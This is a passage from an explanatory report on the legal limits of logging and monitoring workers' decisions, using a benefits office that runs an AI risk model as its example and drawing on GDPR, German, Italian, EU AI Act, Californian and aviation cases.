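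A private employer can often rely on its legitimate interests, if these outweigh the employee's interests and rights. Public authorities cannot use that basis for their official tasks, so the benefits office would usually need a legal obligation or a public task laid down in law. The AI Act's duty to keep automatic logs would be such an obligation once it applies, but it covers only those logs. For the caseworker's typed reason, the office would need another basis, such as its legal task of deciding claims properly and explaining the results.

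If the office relies on a public task as its legal basis for using the data, the caseworker can object on grounds relating to their own situation. The office must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds or needs the data for a legal claim. An open complaint from a claimant would probably be enough to justify continued use, though a manager's wish to complete a ranking probably would not.

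### Using records for a new purpose

Purpose limitation means the office must state specific purposes when it collects the data and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. Under the GDPR, compatibility depends on the link between the old and new purposes, the relationship between the people involved, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences and any safeguards.

Suppose the office told staff that it keeps decision records to answer claimants' complaints. A supervisor who opens one record after a complaint is using it for that purpose. Calculating an average for the whole team to understand a backlog is a new purpose, but probably a compatible one, since it has little effect on any individual. Ranking named caseworkers and disciplining the slowest has a much weaker connection with complaints and can cost someone their job, so it is probably incompatible. (A national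 law that meets certain conditions can permit a new purpose even if it is incompatible.)

Purpose limitation is better at stopping an employer who gradually adds new uses for the data than one who announces every use at the start. If the office had listed performance appraisal among its purposes, the rule would not prevent the ranking. The office would still have to prove that it needed the data for appraisal and that a less detailed record would not do. A purpose such as "improving our service" would not be specific enough.

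Article 25 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires police forces and other authorities that deal with crime to log the collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and deletion of personal data in their systems. They may use these logs only to check that processing was lawful, monitor themselves, protect the data's integrity and security, and support criminal proceedings. A police chief could not, for example, use them to reward the officers who run the most searches per hour.

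The list still permits some discipline, because the directive's preamble counts internal disciplinary proceedings as self-monitoring. The directive also requires that logs of consultations and disclosures make it possible to establish the justification for them, a requirement Britain has dropped. Together, these rules help both claimants and staff, because they let an employer investigate suspected misuse without letting it measure everyone's productivity.

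The directive does not normally cover a benefits office, but CNIL, the French data-protection regulator, has issued advice on logs that applies to ordinary organisations too. Its 2021 recommendation on logging treats records of who accessed what mainly as a security measure and generally recommends keeping them for six months to a year. CNIL's guide to data security lists using these logs to count staff working hours as an example of misuse.

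A decision record has a wider purpose than a security log, because claimants need it to challenge decisions. The benefits office could still adopt the police directive's method and list every permitted use. The list might include answering a claimant, auditing a sample of decisions and investigating a specific suspicion of misconduct. A manager who wanted to rank staff would then have to ask for a change to the list, and staff could object before the ranking existed.

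### Amazon's warehouse scanners

Data minimisation is the rule that an organisation may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. In a French case about Amazon, a regulator and a court applied the GDPR differently to detailed records of work.

Employees in Amazon's French warehouses carry scanners that record each item they store, pick or pack. In December 2023 CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million, partly because of three indicators that the company calculated from the scans. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes the indicators. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, later accepted them, and PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports its reasons.

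| Indicator | What it measured, according to CNIL | CNIL's objection | The court's reason for accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun" | An item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one | Monitored storage work to the second | Helped find storage errors and did not force anyone to work faster |
| "Idle time" | A scanner inactive for ten minutes or more | Employees might have to justify any interruption | Covered only long gaps and did not govern legal breaks |
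| "Latency under ten minutes" | An interruption of between one and ten minutes | Employees might have to justify even very short pauses | Applied only just before and after scheduled breaks |

CNIL describes the last indicator as recording short interruptions in general, while PPC Land's account of the judgment limits it to the periods around breaks. This difference may explain part of the disagreement, because an indicator that runs all day is much more intrusive than one that checks whether people return from lunch on time.

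The court agreed with CNIL that Amazon had kept too much data for too long. Amazon stored all the indicators for 31 days and used them for purposes including reassigning staff, coaching them, planning work and assessing performance. *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a bulletin from ACA-Europe, an association of administrative courts, reports that the judges objected to keeping the indicators for that period without distinguishing between them. The court reduced the fine to €15 million in December 2025.

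Amazon lost this point because it had to prove compliance and could not show why it needed each indicator for 31 days. CNIL thought that supervisors could help an employee in difficulty by using live data along with selected summary figures, such as weekly ones. It also thought that weekly statistics for each employee were enough for assessment and training. CNIL, the stricter of the two bodies, therefore still accepted that an employer may measure individual performance.

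The judgment does not make it automatically unlawful for the benefits office to measure decision time. But the office would have to explain why a manager needs the exact time of every click rather than a weekly figure. The Conseil d'État's decision binds only French authorities, and the court declined to ask the EU's Court of Justice for an interpretation, so other countries may set different limits.

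Minimisation can change individual fields too. The caseworker's record needs to show that they opened the wage statement before starting the investigation. Times to the nearest minute, with a number for the order of events, would show this just as well as times to the millisecond and would be less useful for measuring the caseworker's pauses.

Sometimes the law requires records that identify people more precisely. CNIL also criticised Amazon because several people shared an account for the video surveillance software, which made it hard to tell who had viewed or changed anything. The Finnish hospital had a similar problem because its register named only the unit that had opened a file.

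### How long to keep the record

Organisations have reasons both to keep records longer and to delete them sooner. The AI Act will require deployers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, and someone may bring a legal claim years after the decision. But the GDPR requires organisations to delete personal data, or make them anonymous, once they no longer need them for their purpose.

Suppose an office in Germany stops a claimant's payments on 12 May 2028, and the claimant learns of the decision the same day.

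| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2028 | The usual one-month deadline for objecting to a benefits decision ends |
| 12 November 2028 | The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs ends |
| 31 December 2031 | The ordinary three-year limitation period for civil claims ends |

German law starts the three-year limitation period at the end of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant learned, or should have learned, of the relevant facts. If the claimant discovers a hidden fault in the model in 2030, the period could last until the end of 2033. France's ordinary limitation period for civil claims is five years.

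The office could delete everything in November 2028, but a claimant who sued for compensation two years later might then have no evidence of what the caseworker saw. It could instead keep everything until the last possible claim expired, which would leave it with several years of minute-by-minute data about each employee. The GDPR allows an organisation to refuse deletion when it needs data for legal claims, but the possibility that somebody might sue is a weak reason to keep a record of every caseworker's clicks.

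A better solution is to set a separate retention period for each part of the record. The office could keep the automatic logs for six months and the core of the decision record until the main deadline for claims passes. That core would include the displayed score, the documents opened, the choice, the reason and the responsible caseworker. The office could delete figures used to manage workload after a few weeks. If a claimant complains, it can suspend deletion for that case alone.

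Keeping Amazon's indicators for 31 days can be too long even though the AI Act's logs must be kept for at least six months, because the two records serve different purposes. Amazon used its indicators to manage employees, whereas the logs help identify risks and monitor an AI system. An office could lawfully keep the time of a score for six months to investigate faults, but break the law by showing that same time on a manager's performance page for a month. Separate periods only make sense if the manager cannot freely open the log that is kept longer.

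It is safer for a deployer to keep logs for the AI Act's six-month minimum and make sure they contain no more about staff than necessary. Because the Act lets other law set a different period, a deployer might argue that the general duty to minimise data permits it to delete logs sooner. That reading is risky because the exception would then leave little of the minimum.

Employees may want a record kept for longer. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a person who needs data for a legal claim can ask an organisation to keep the data but restrict their use, even if the organisation no longer needs them. The slow caseworker could use this right to preserve the decision times behind the warning, along with any log the phone system held of their calls to claimants.

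### Assessing the risks and telling staff

An organisation must carry out a data-protection impact assessment before processing data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people. EU regulators' guidelines list nine warning signs and suggest that processing with any two of them usually requires an assessment. The signs include systematic monitoring, scoring, and data about people in a weaker position, such as employees, and detailed decision records could involve all three.

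The office will probably think of the claimants first, because the model scores them. It must also examine the risks to caseworkers, including the chance that a manager will misuse the records. Under the GDPR, it should seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, where appropriate. A caseworker could have pointed out at this stage that the system did not include phone calls.

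The European Commission explains that Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of a high-risk system to use the provider's information about it in their data-protection impact assessment. The provider may know, for example, that the software records how long each page stays open. If a serious risk remains after the deployer has planned its safeguards, it must consult the data-protection regulator before it starts using the system.

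When the office collects data about staff, it must also tell them what it will use the data for, who will receive the data, how long it will keep the data and on what legal basis it will use the data. Publishing a policy on the intranet may not be enough. CNIL found that until April 2020 Amazon had not made sure that temporary warehouse workers received its privacy policy before the scanners began collecting data about them.

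### The bank customer who was also an employee

People can ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data and for information about how it uses that data. The claimant and the caseworker may each want to learn something about the other from a decision record. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this conflict in *Pankki S* (2023).

A man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank learned in 2014 that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times in late 2013. The bank later dismissed him. In May 2018, four days after the GDPR began to apply, he asked the bank who had looked at his data, exactly when, and why. The bank explained why but refused to name the staff.

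According to the bank, a customer he advised was owed money by someone who shared his surname. Its internal auditors had checked whether he was the debtor, which could have created a conflict of interest, and concluded that there was no conflict. He doubted this explanation. Finland's data-protection authority rejected his complaint on the grounds that the log data concerned the employees who had looked him up, not him.

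The CJEU disagreed in part, holding that he was entitled to know the dates and purposes of the searches. The dates let him check whether each search was lawful at the time, and the log's record of how often staff had looked could help him test the bank's explanation. He had this right even though he had also been an employee. The right covered searches made before the GDPR applied because he made his request afterwards.

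He had no general right to the names. People can normally learn who the "recipients" of their data are, but employees who follow their employer's instructions do not count as recipients. An organisation must disclose the employees' names only if a person needs them to exercise GDPR rights effectively, and it must take the employees' own rights into account. If the man still doubted the bank's explanation, he could complain to the regulator, which can demand the full log.

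In the benefits office, a claimant could therefore learn that someone opened their file at 10:14 on 12 May to assess a possible overpayment, but not necessarily who it was. This is a reasonable compromise when the complaint is about the office's decision. It works less well for a claimant who suspects that a former husband on the staff has read their file, because the date and official purpose would not show whether he had. The ruling protects employees who acted on their employer's instructions, so an employee who was snooping has a weaker claim to anonymity.

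Denmark's regulator has a rule of thumb for such requests, according to the law firm CLEMENS's *Insight into personal data processing includes log files*. The organisation should normally name the employee if the requester gives a specific reason for needing the name. If the requester only wants to see the log in general, the employee's interests may justify leaving out the name. The organisation must also check whether disclosure would violate the employee's rights, which could matter if a claimant had threatened staff.

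The caseworker can use the right of access as well. Personal data include opinions and assessments, so the caseworker could ask for the nine-minute average, a manager's notes about it and the office's purpose in calculating it. They could then challenge the use of the data or ask the office to correct mistakes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. If that became law, employers might try to refuse requests that employees make during a dispute over a warning or dismissal.

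### What national employment rules can change

Article 88 of the GDPR lets EU countries adopt more specific rules on employees' data, through legislation or collective agreements. These rules must protect employees' dignity, interests and fundamental rights, particularly in relation to transparency, data transfers within a group of companies and monitoring at work. The Court of Justice has made it harder for governments and employers to use Article 88 to avoid the rest of the GDPR.

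The first of its two main rulings concerned schools in Hesse. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the education ministry let pupils follow lessons by live video and required the consent of pupils or their parents, but not of the teachers. A committee representing the teachers challenged this in court. The ministry relied on a state law that allowed employers to process data necessary for the employment relationship.

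In *Hauptpersonalrat der Lehrerinnen und Lehrer beim Hessischen Kultusministerium* (2023), the CJEU held that a national rule does not qualify under Article 88 of the GDPR if it merely repeats the regulation's general conditions. Hesse's rule appeared to do this, but the CJEU left the final decision to the German court. If the rule did not qualify, the German court would have to disregard it unless it could serve as a legal basis for a public task or legal obligation. *C-34/21*, a commentary on the case, notes that German federal law and other German states have similar provisions, so the ruling was important beyond Hesse.

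The judges did not rule that the teachers had to consent. They confirmed that Article 88 covers civil servants, so specific national rules could protect the benefits caseworker under any type of contract. Where no valid national rule exists, the GDPR applies directly.

In *MK v K GmbH* (2024), the CJEU applied similar limits to agreements between employers and works councils, elected bodies that represent staff. A German company wanted to test Workday, a personnel system, and agreed with its works council which data it could transfer, including names, start dates, places of work and work contact details. During the test, the company could not use Workday to appraise staff.

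The chair of the works council complained that the company had also sent his private contact details, pay, tax number, nationality and marital status to its parent company's server in the United States. He argued that invented data would have been enough for a test.

The German court asked whether judges should defer to the parties to the agreement on what was necessary, since they knew the workplace best. The CJEU accepted that the parties are usually well placed to judge this, but held that they may not give up the GDPR's protection for economic or practical reasons. Such an agreement must meet the GDPR's general requirements, including necessity, and courts can review it fully.

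Germany's Federal Labour Court then awarded the man €200 for his loss of control over the data, according to the CJEU's *Overview of the months of April and May* (2025). The company had transferred more data than the agreement allowed, and the extra transfer was not necessary. A single payment of €200 will hardly deter a large employer, although the same award to 1,000 employees would cost €200,000.

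The Workday agreement is a useful model in one respect, because it named the permitted data and ruled out appraisal during the test. A benefits office could make a similar agreement that bars managers from using decision records to rank staff. But unnecessary monitoring would remain unlawful even if staff representatives agreed to it, for instance in return for higher pay.

### British guidance on monitoring

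Britain's data-protection regulator published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. The regulator allows monitoring but expects employers to have a clear purpose, choose the least intrusive way of achieving it and tell workers what they are doing and why. It accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, and considers consent unsuitable in most cases because of the imbalance of power between workers and employers.

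The regulator's examples of practices that require an impact assessment include keystroke monitoring and performance monitoring that could cost a worker money. A British call centre that linked AI scores to pay would therefore have to examine the risks first. The guidance predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so employers should check for an updated version.

### The EU ban on inferring emotions

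Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban goes further than the GDPR's balancing tests, and an employer cannot avoid it by obtaining consent, writing a better privacy notice or deleting the results quickly.

The European Commission's guidelines interpret the ban as covering systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. An EU call centre could not use AI to detect anger in its employees' voices for appraisal, but it could analyse a written transcript for negative words, because the words themselves are not biometric data. The ban does not normally protect staff at the British call centres that use sentiment analysis, because those centres are outside the EU.

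The same distinction would apply to a decision record. The benefits office would break the ban if it used AI to infer a caseworker's frustration from their typing rhythm. Searching the caseworker's override comments for irritated words would not break it. One team of researchers used this method to find faulty hospital alerts, but if a manager used it to find irritable employees, the office would have to justify the new purpose under the GDPR.

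## Labour-law limits and the role of worker representatives

A German benefits office that meets every data-protection rule on decision records may still need its staff representatives' agreement before it starts keeping them. Labour law also limits what an employer may do to an employee based on a log, but in Germany it is much more effective at preventing monitoring than at keeping log data out of a dismissal case.

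### Germany's test for monitoring devices

Section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils a right of co-determination over technical devices "intended" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Co-determination means the employer needs the council's agreement. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. A council can also ask a court to stop an employer who goes ahead without agreement.

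Since the 1970s the Federal Labour Court has interpreted "intended" to mean objectively suited to monitoring, whatever the employer plans to do with the device. The test can therefore cover a log that an office keeps only to answer claimants, which a literal reading would exempt. The law firm Heuking's *CJEU on the GDPR in Court Proceedings* (2026) lists log file evaluations, security monitoring and collaboration tools among the systems that need the council's agreement.

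The caseworker's decision record easily meets this test because it links a staff number to the time of each action. A promise never to rank anyone would not exempt the record from the rule, though it might help persuade the council to agree.

The Works Constitution Act covers private employers. Staff councils in public offices have similar rights under federal and state laws, though the authority can make the final decision on some matters. Co-determination applies only where legislation leaves the employer a choice. Once the AI Act's logging duties begin, a council could not veto logs that the Act requires, but it could negotiate over who may open them and whether the software calculates averages for each person.

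### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

Whether the employer can see the data also matters. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court decided a dispute at a company that Fingerle and Schubert (2024) describe as a global medical technology manufacturer. The company let staff use ChatGPT for work if they wished, through private accounts they paid for themselves, and published guidelines on its intranet. The group works council asked for an urgent order to block ChatGPT and forbid its use.

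The court refused because, as Schulke and Papke explain in *Germany*, the company had not installed ChatGPT or supplied accounts, and could not monitor employees' private accounts. It could at most see browser records, and an agreement with the council already covered browser use. The court also treated the guidelines as rules about how to do the work, which do not need the council's consent. The council still had a right to be informed and consulted about AI, but could not use that right to stop the company.

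Schulke and Papke expect the assessment to differ if an employer provides company accounts. A benefits office that gave its caseworkers an AI assistant and could look up what they asked it would therefore probably need its staff council's agreement. The Hamburg decision came from a first-instance court in urgent proceedings, so other courts may not follow it.

The ruling could lead employers to avoid negotiations by leaving staff to use private accounts. Nobody could then check later what the AI advised, which would be worse for a claimant than a log with strict limits on its use.

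### Evidence from logs in dismissal cases

An employee facing dismissal may hope that the court will refuse to consider data the employer already has. The leading German case in which a court refused such evidence is from 2017, and Luther's *Evidence from long-term keylogger surveillance cannot be used in a dismissal lawsuit* (2018) describes it in detail.

A company had banned private use of its computers. It told staff by email that it would log all internet traffic and asked anyone who disagreed to object, which nobody did. It then installed software on a web developer's computer that recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots. The developer admitted to spending up to three hours on a computer game over several months and up to ten minutes a day on emails for his father's firm, all during breaks. The keylogger data showed much more private use, and the company dismissed him.

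The employee won in every court. The Federal Labour Court held that his silence was not consent, and that the company's email had also understated the extent of the monitoring. It compared the keylogger to constant video surveillance, which an employer could justify only with concrete evidence of a serious breach of duty. Without the keylogger data, the company could not prove its case. The judges thought saving only the browser history would have been acceptable even without prior suspicion.

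An openly announced decision record that covers only the claim page is closer to a browser history than to a keylogger. If the office also recorded keystrokes and screenshots, the record would be much closer to what the court condemned.

In 2023 Germany's Federal Labour Court made it easier for employers to use data they had obtained improperly as evidence. A foundry had accused a worker of entering the site, leaving before an overtime shift started and expecting pay for it. The evidence came from a clearly marked camera at the gate. According to *Germany / Federal Labour Court / 2 AZR 296/22*, a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency, the worker objected that, under the policy on the signs, recordings would be kept for only 96 hours. The judges held that a court may normally use recordings from open surveillance to prove intentional misconduct, even if the surveillance did not fully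 comply with data-protection law. They allowed for an exception where the surveillance itself seriously violates fundamental rights.

The worker also relied on a works agreement that barred evaluation of the data (PwC, *BAG*). The court rejected this argument, holding that an employer and a works council cannot ban evidence from court proceedings (POELLATH, *BAG decides on open video surveillance*, 2023).

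*2 AZR 297/22* (2023), the Bundesarbeitsgericht's judgment in a parallel case, extends this reasoning to an electronic attendance log. The foundry accused this worker of skipping the shift and also of holding a colleague's card to the reader. The court found that a simple denial was not enough. The worker should have said whether he had stayed on the site the whole time or left and come back, and whether he had used the card at all. The court sent both cases back to a lower court for a new hearing.

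Later that year a Bremen court applied the 2023 ruling to employees whose work resembled the caseworker's. *Fristlose Kündigungen bei Performa Nord wirksam* (Arbeitsgericht Bremen-Bremerhaven, 2023) concerns two people who answered a public telephone line for the city. Their employer analysed three months of call data and dismissed both without notice or a prior warning. The employer expected staff to spend 60% of a rostered day on the phone, a figure that allowed for follow-up work and screen breaks. On certain days one of them spent 30% to 35% of the day on the phone, and the other 16% to 33%.

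An agreement with the staff council prohibited using the data to check performance or conduct, but the council had expressly consented to this analysis and later consented to the dismissals. The court upheld both dismissals without deciding whether the employer had obtained the data lawfully. It concluded that the shortfall was too large to be explained by poor performance alone and showed deliberate neglect. That inference from a few percentages is questionable, because a log can miss real work, as the example of the slow caseworker's telephone calls shows. However, the employer had made allowances for work away from the phone.

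In June 2026 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the GDPR does not automatically bar evidence obtained in breach of data-protection law. ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026) summarises the case, which involved a heating company that had logged in to a former employee's private eBay account to find out whether she had sold its goods. Heuking notes that employers who obtain evidence this way can still face fines and claims for damages, and that national courts may still exclude evidence after particularly serious violations. The keylogger ruling may therefore still stand.

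If the German office dismissed the slow caseworker because of the nine-minute average, the 2023 ruling would help the office less than it helped the foundry, because taking longer over a claim is not in itself intentional misconduct. If the office instead accused the caseworker of deliberately idling, the caseworker would have to say what they were doing during the gaps. Simply saying they were working might not be enough, but a list of calls from the phone system would be a strong answer.

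### Clauses in real agreements

These disputes show what agreements on logs can achieve. The table also includes a well-known American example from the Teamsters union's national contract with the delivery company UPS.

| Agreement | Clause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bremen telephone line | No use of call data to check performance or conduct | The staff council consented to an exception, and two people lost their jobs |
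| German foundry | No evaluation of certain personal data | Could not stop a court from considering the evidence |
| Hamburg medical technology group | Rules on the use of internet browsers | Already covered the only ChatGPT records the employer could see |
| UPS and the Teamsters | Limits on dismissing drivers solely on GPS data, with an exception for dishonesty | The company needs direct observation or other evidence for most offences |

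If a clause prohibits "performance monitoring" without defining it, it is unclear whether a manager may calculate a team average. The benefits office and its staff council should list the reports that managers may see and bar anyone from producing others. They should also agree on a procedure for suspected misconduct that lets the employee explain any gaps before the office decides on discipline. This procedure is particularly useful because an agreement cannot keep the data out of court.

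The agreement should not depend entirely on the council's goodwill. In Bremen, the council that had negotiated the protection also consented to the exception. The agreement could require written grounds for suspicion before the council consents to an exception, so that the employee can challenge those grounds later.

### Italy's exception for work tools

Article 4 of Italy's Workers' Statute, which dates from 1970 and was rewritten in 2015, restricts equipment that makes it possible to monitor workers remotely. An employer may install it only for organisational or production needs, safety at work or the protection of company property, and needs an agreement with union representatives or, failing that, permission from the labour inspectorate.

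The agreement requirement does not apply to tools that employees use to do their work, or to equipment that records access and attendance. A caseworker cannot assess claims without the claim page, so an office could argue that the page is a work tool. That argument would be harder to make for an extra program that measures how long each document stays open, since the caseworker does not need it for the job.

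Italy's data-protection regulator has interpreted the exception narrowly for email. In 2024 it advised that employers could collect email logs (data such as sender, recipient and time) and keep them for a limited period, normally no more than 21 days, as part of running the email system. An employer who wants to keep them longer may need a union agreement or permission. If the regulator took a similar view of decision records, an office could not rely on the exception to store a caseworker's clicks for years.

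Article 4 lets an employer that has met the conditions use the information for all purposes connected with the employment relationship, including discipline. The employer must first tell staff how the tools work and how it may carry out checks, and it must comply with data-protection law. An Italian office that did all this could therefore use a decision record against a caseworker, whereas a German agreement might forbid managers to do so.

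The Italian commentator in Luther's case report thinks that continuous monitoring, such as constant remote checks of the websites staff visit, would still be unlawful after the reform. In 2005 a Milan appeal court had ruled against a program called Super Scout, which monitored employees' internet use, and would not let the employer use its data to justify a dismissal.

In Austria, monitoring that affects human dignity needs a works agreement or, where there is no works council, each employee's consent, but monitoring that violates human dignity is unlawful even if everyone agrees to it. The Austrian commentator in the same report nevertheless thinks a court there would probably still consider evidence from an unlawful keylogger.

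### What EU law adds

Article 26(7) of the AI Act gives staff less power than German or Italian law. It requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace, but it does not require anyone's consent. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and leaves stronger national rights in place.

The article may not cover the caseworker. It requires employers to tell workers that they will be "subject to the use" of the system, but the risk model scores claimants, not staff. On a narrow reading, the office would not have to inform its caseworkers under this rule. If the office added AI software that used decision records to evaluate staff, caseworkers would clearly be subject to that software, which would itself be high-risk. It is safest to inform caseworkers in both situations, especially as the GDPR already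 requires the office to explain what data it collects about them.

The Platform Work Directive gives much stronger rights, but only to people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. Platforms must explain their automated monitoring and decision systems to workers and their representatives. A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must respond to the review request within two weeks. The directive also bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional state or private conversations.

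EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A rider in a country that missed the deadline generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private platform, so the first step is to check the national legislation.

An ordinary benefits office is not a digital labour platform, so the directive would not protect the caseworker. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workplaces generally. The request creates no rights by itself.

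### California's three laws

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed three laws on monitoring and automated decisions at work. None of them requires an employer to get staff representatives' consent, and none prohibits an ordinary decision log.

| Law | Main rule | What an employer may still do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | No discipline or dismissal based solely on an automated decision system; a person must corroborate a decision based primarily on one | Discipline staff after a manager reads the log |
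| AB 1883 | No AI surveillance tools that infer emotions or collect data from the nervous system | Record times, clicks, choices and reasons |
| AB 1331 | No monitoring of employees in workplace bathrooms, with limited exceptions | Record activity at the desk, including gaps |

SB 947 matters most to the slow caseworker. It applies to public and private employers from 1 July 2027. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) defines an automated decision system as a process derived from AI, statistics or data analytics that produces a simplified output, such as a score, to assist or replace human judgement. The definition excludes databases and other compilations of data.

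A decision log is therefore not an automated decision system. SB 947 does not apply if the manager reads the log's entries and concludes that a caseworker is too slow, but it does apply if software scores caseworkers and the manager issues a warning mainly because of a low score. It is less clear whether the bill covers a page of average times. An average is a simplified output, but an employer might argue that plain arithmetic is not data analytics.

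Even where the law applies, corroboration can be weak, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. A reviewer could recalculate the nine-minute average from the log, get the same result and approve the warning without learning about the telephone calls. The text mentions witness interviews and employees' work as other possible evidence, but does not require either. But if the reviewer concludes that the output is incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

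An employer that relied primarily on such a system must tell the employee in writing that it did so, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact. The employee can also ask for a meaningful description of their own data. An earlier version of the bill would have let workers demand a copy of the last 12 months of data, which would have been more useful for finding gaps. Under California's four-year retention rule, the data should still exist if a dispute reaches court.

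If a case reaches court and it is clear that the employer used such a system for a disciplinary decision, SB 947 requires the employer to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Employers therefore have a reason to keep decision records on their own managers, showing what output the managers saw and what else they checked. The penalty is only $500 per violation, though courts can award other remedies.

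A union can waive SB 947 only in a collective agreement that does so explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. The law is narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025. According to the National Law Review (2026), the earlier bill would have covered independent contractors and nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion.

The text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) covers any AI surveillance tool that recognises or infers an employee's emotional state, whereas the EU's ban on inferring emotions is limited to biometric data. AB 1883 could therefore cover software that labels caseworkers' typed override reasons as angry. Searching those reasons for particular words without AI would probably remain lawful. The law also allows tools that ensure safety.

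AB 1331 (CalMatters, 2026) has little effect on decision records. It lets employees leave monitoring devices behind when they enter a bathroom, with an exception for some who must stay available during breaks. The claim page could still show eight minutes without activity, and a manager could still ask about them. Earlier versions would also have restricted devices that workers carry off duty and monitoring in other employee-only areas.

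### Australian proposals

In October 2026, a report from the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute recommended that Australian federal law require workplace monitoring to be "fair and reasonable", according to Information Age. Under the proposal, workers could take complaints to the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, and unions and employers would settle the details for each workplace through bargaining.

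Such a test could cover the slow caseworker's warning even if the manager had read the log without any software. But "fair and reasonable" is vague, so employers would not know exactly what it allowed until the commission had decided some cases.

Some states have acted separately. In July 2026 Victoria proposed letting employers collect biometric data only if no less intrusive method would work. In late 2025 New South Wales introduced legislation that would let unions investigate AI and automated systems that allocate work. This could help employees, who usually see only the average the software produces, because union officials could examine how it is calculated before anyone is disciplined for it.

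### Delay and cost

Employers object that consent rules slow ordinary changes. Because German courts ask only whether a device is suited to monitoring, almost any office software can need the works council's agreement. The main German employers' confederation wants the law to cover only devices that employers intend to use for monitoring. Schulke and Papke welcomed the Hamburg ruling partly because it lets companies introduce ChatGPT policies at short notice. Negotiations also cost employers money. For example, when a German works council has to assess AI, the law presumes that it needs an outside expert, and the employer pays.

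American employers have raised similar concerns about laws that do not involve worker representatives. The California Hospital Association opposed SB 947 as part of a coalition, according to its *Bill Tracker* (2026). The National Law Review reports that opponents of AB 1883 feared early versions might ban basic security cameras and sensors that detect tired drivers. The final law includes a safety exception that partly addresses this concern.

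Unions generally reply that employees accept new technology more readily when their representatives have helped to shape it, and that early negotiation costs less than a dispute later. They also say that monitoring harms staff. The Australian union that described panic attacks at a warehouse told researchers that workers felt ashamed when employers monitored their toilet breaks.

The Hamburg case partly supports the unions' reply. The company did not need to negotiate over browser records when staff began using ChatGPT, because it already had an agreement on browsers. A framework agreement can take months to negotiate, but it can then cover many later changes. The employers' objection is reasonable for minor updates, such as a change to the colour of a risk score, which should not require bargaining.

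The benefits office and its staff council could agree that most updates need only a notice. The council would have to consent if an update recorded something new about caseworkers, gave more managers access to the records or compared colleagues with one another. Under that rule, the office could have kept changing its claim page by giving notice, but it would have had to discuss the page of average decision times with the council before any manager saw it. The caseworkers' representatives could then have asked why that page left out telephone calls.

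## Storing and opening records without continuous monitoring

An office can record every decision and still stop managers from browsing the records. Airlines, for example, have recorded every flight for decades under laws and union agreements that limit who may use the recordings and for what.

### Cockpit voice recorders

When American regulators first proposed voice recorders for airliner cockpits in 1963, the pilots' union ALPA feared that employers and the government would use the recordings to punish pilots. It wanted a rule that limited their use to accident investigations. ALPA's *Cockpit Image Recorders Not Needed Or Wanted* (2004) recounts that the final rule stopped the Federal Aviation Administration from using the recordings in enforcement cases but did not restrict employers.

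After a Delta crash in Dallas in 1988, television news broadcast the cockpit recording, and outraged pilots demanded better protection. Congress passed a law in 1990 that has kept recordings of domestic accidents off the air. The Air Line Pilots Association also wanted to keep them out of lawsuits, but the law lets a party obtain a recording if the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial. In 2004, only union contracts stopped U.S. airlines from using the recordings for discipline, and many pilots had no such contract.

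After the Colgan Air crash of 2009, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, recommended that airlines regularly review cockpit audio, with safeguards against punishment, according to the news site AVweb. The *Pilot Professionalism Assurance Act* (2010), a Senate bill that never became law, would have let airlines discipline or dismiss pilots over what the recorders captured, even if a contract forbade it. The Air Line Pilots Association objected that managers would judge conversations out of context, according to Safety+Health's *Pilots association opposes monitoring of flight recorders*.

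Under international rules, a country that investigates an accident may release cockpit recordings for another purpose only if its designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to investigations. In its position paper *Use of Flight Recorders* (2023), the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, calls for removing that exception. A ban without exceptions would not suit decision records, because claimants need them to challenge decisions.

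Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) also restricts airlines' own use of cockpit audio in *CAT.GEN.MPA.195 Handling of flight recorder recordings*. Apart from checking that the recorder works, an airline may use the audio only to maintain or improve safety, and only with a written procedure and the prior consent of everyone concerned. After an accident, the airline must preserve the recordings for 60 days unless the investigators direct otherwise.

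Pilots have also tried to protect themselves by limiting how much the recorder keeps. IFALPA defends the button that lets crews erase the recording, partly because airline staff have listened to crews' conversations for internal purposes. It also wants the recorder to hold only the current flight. But in January 2026 the American regulator, the FAA, raised the required recording time for new airliners from two hours to 25, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data* (2026). Investigators had lost the audio from Alaska Airlines Flight 1282. That loss also prompted an FAA safety alert, which Godlewski (2026) describes in *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*.

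A caseworker who can erase records could delete the evidence a claimant needs. A benefits office should therefore protect its staff from surveillance mainly by limiting who can open the records.

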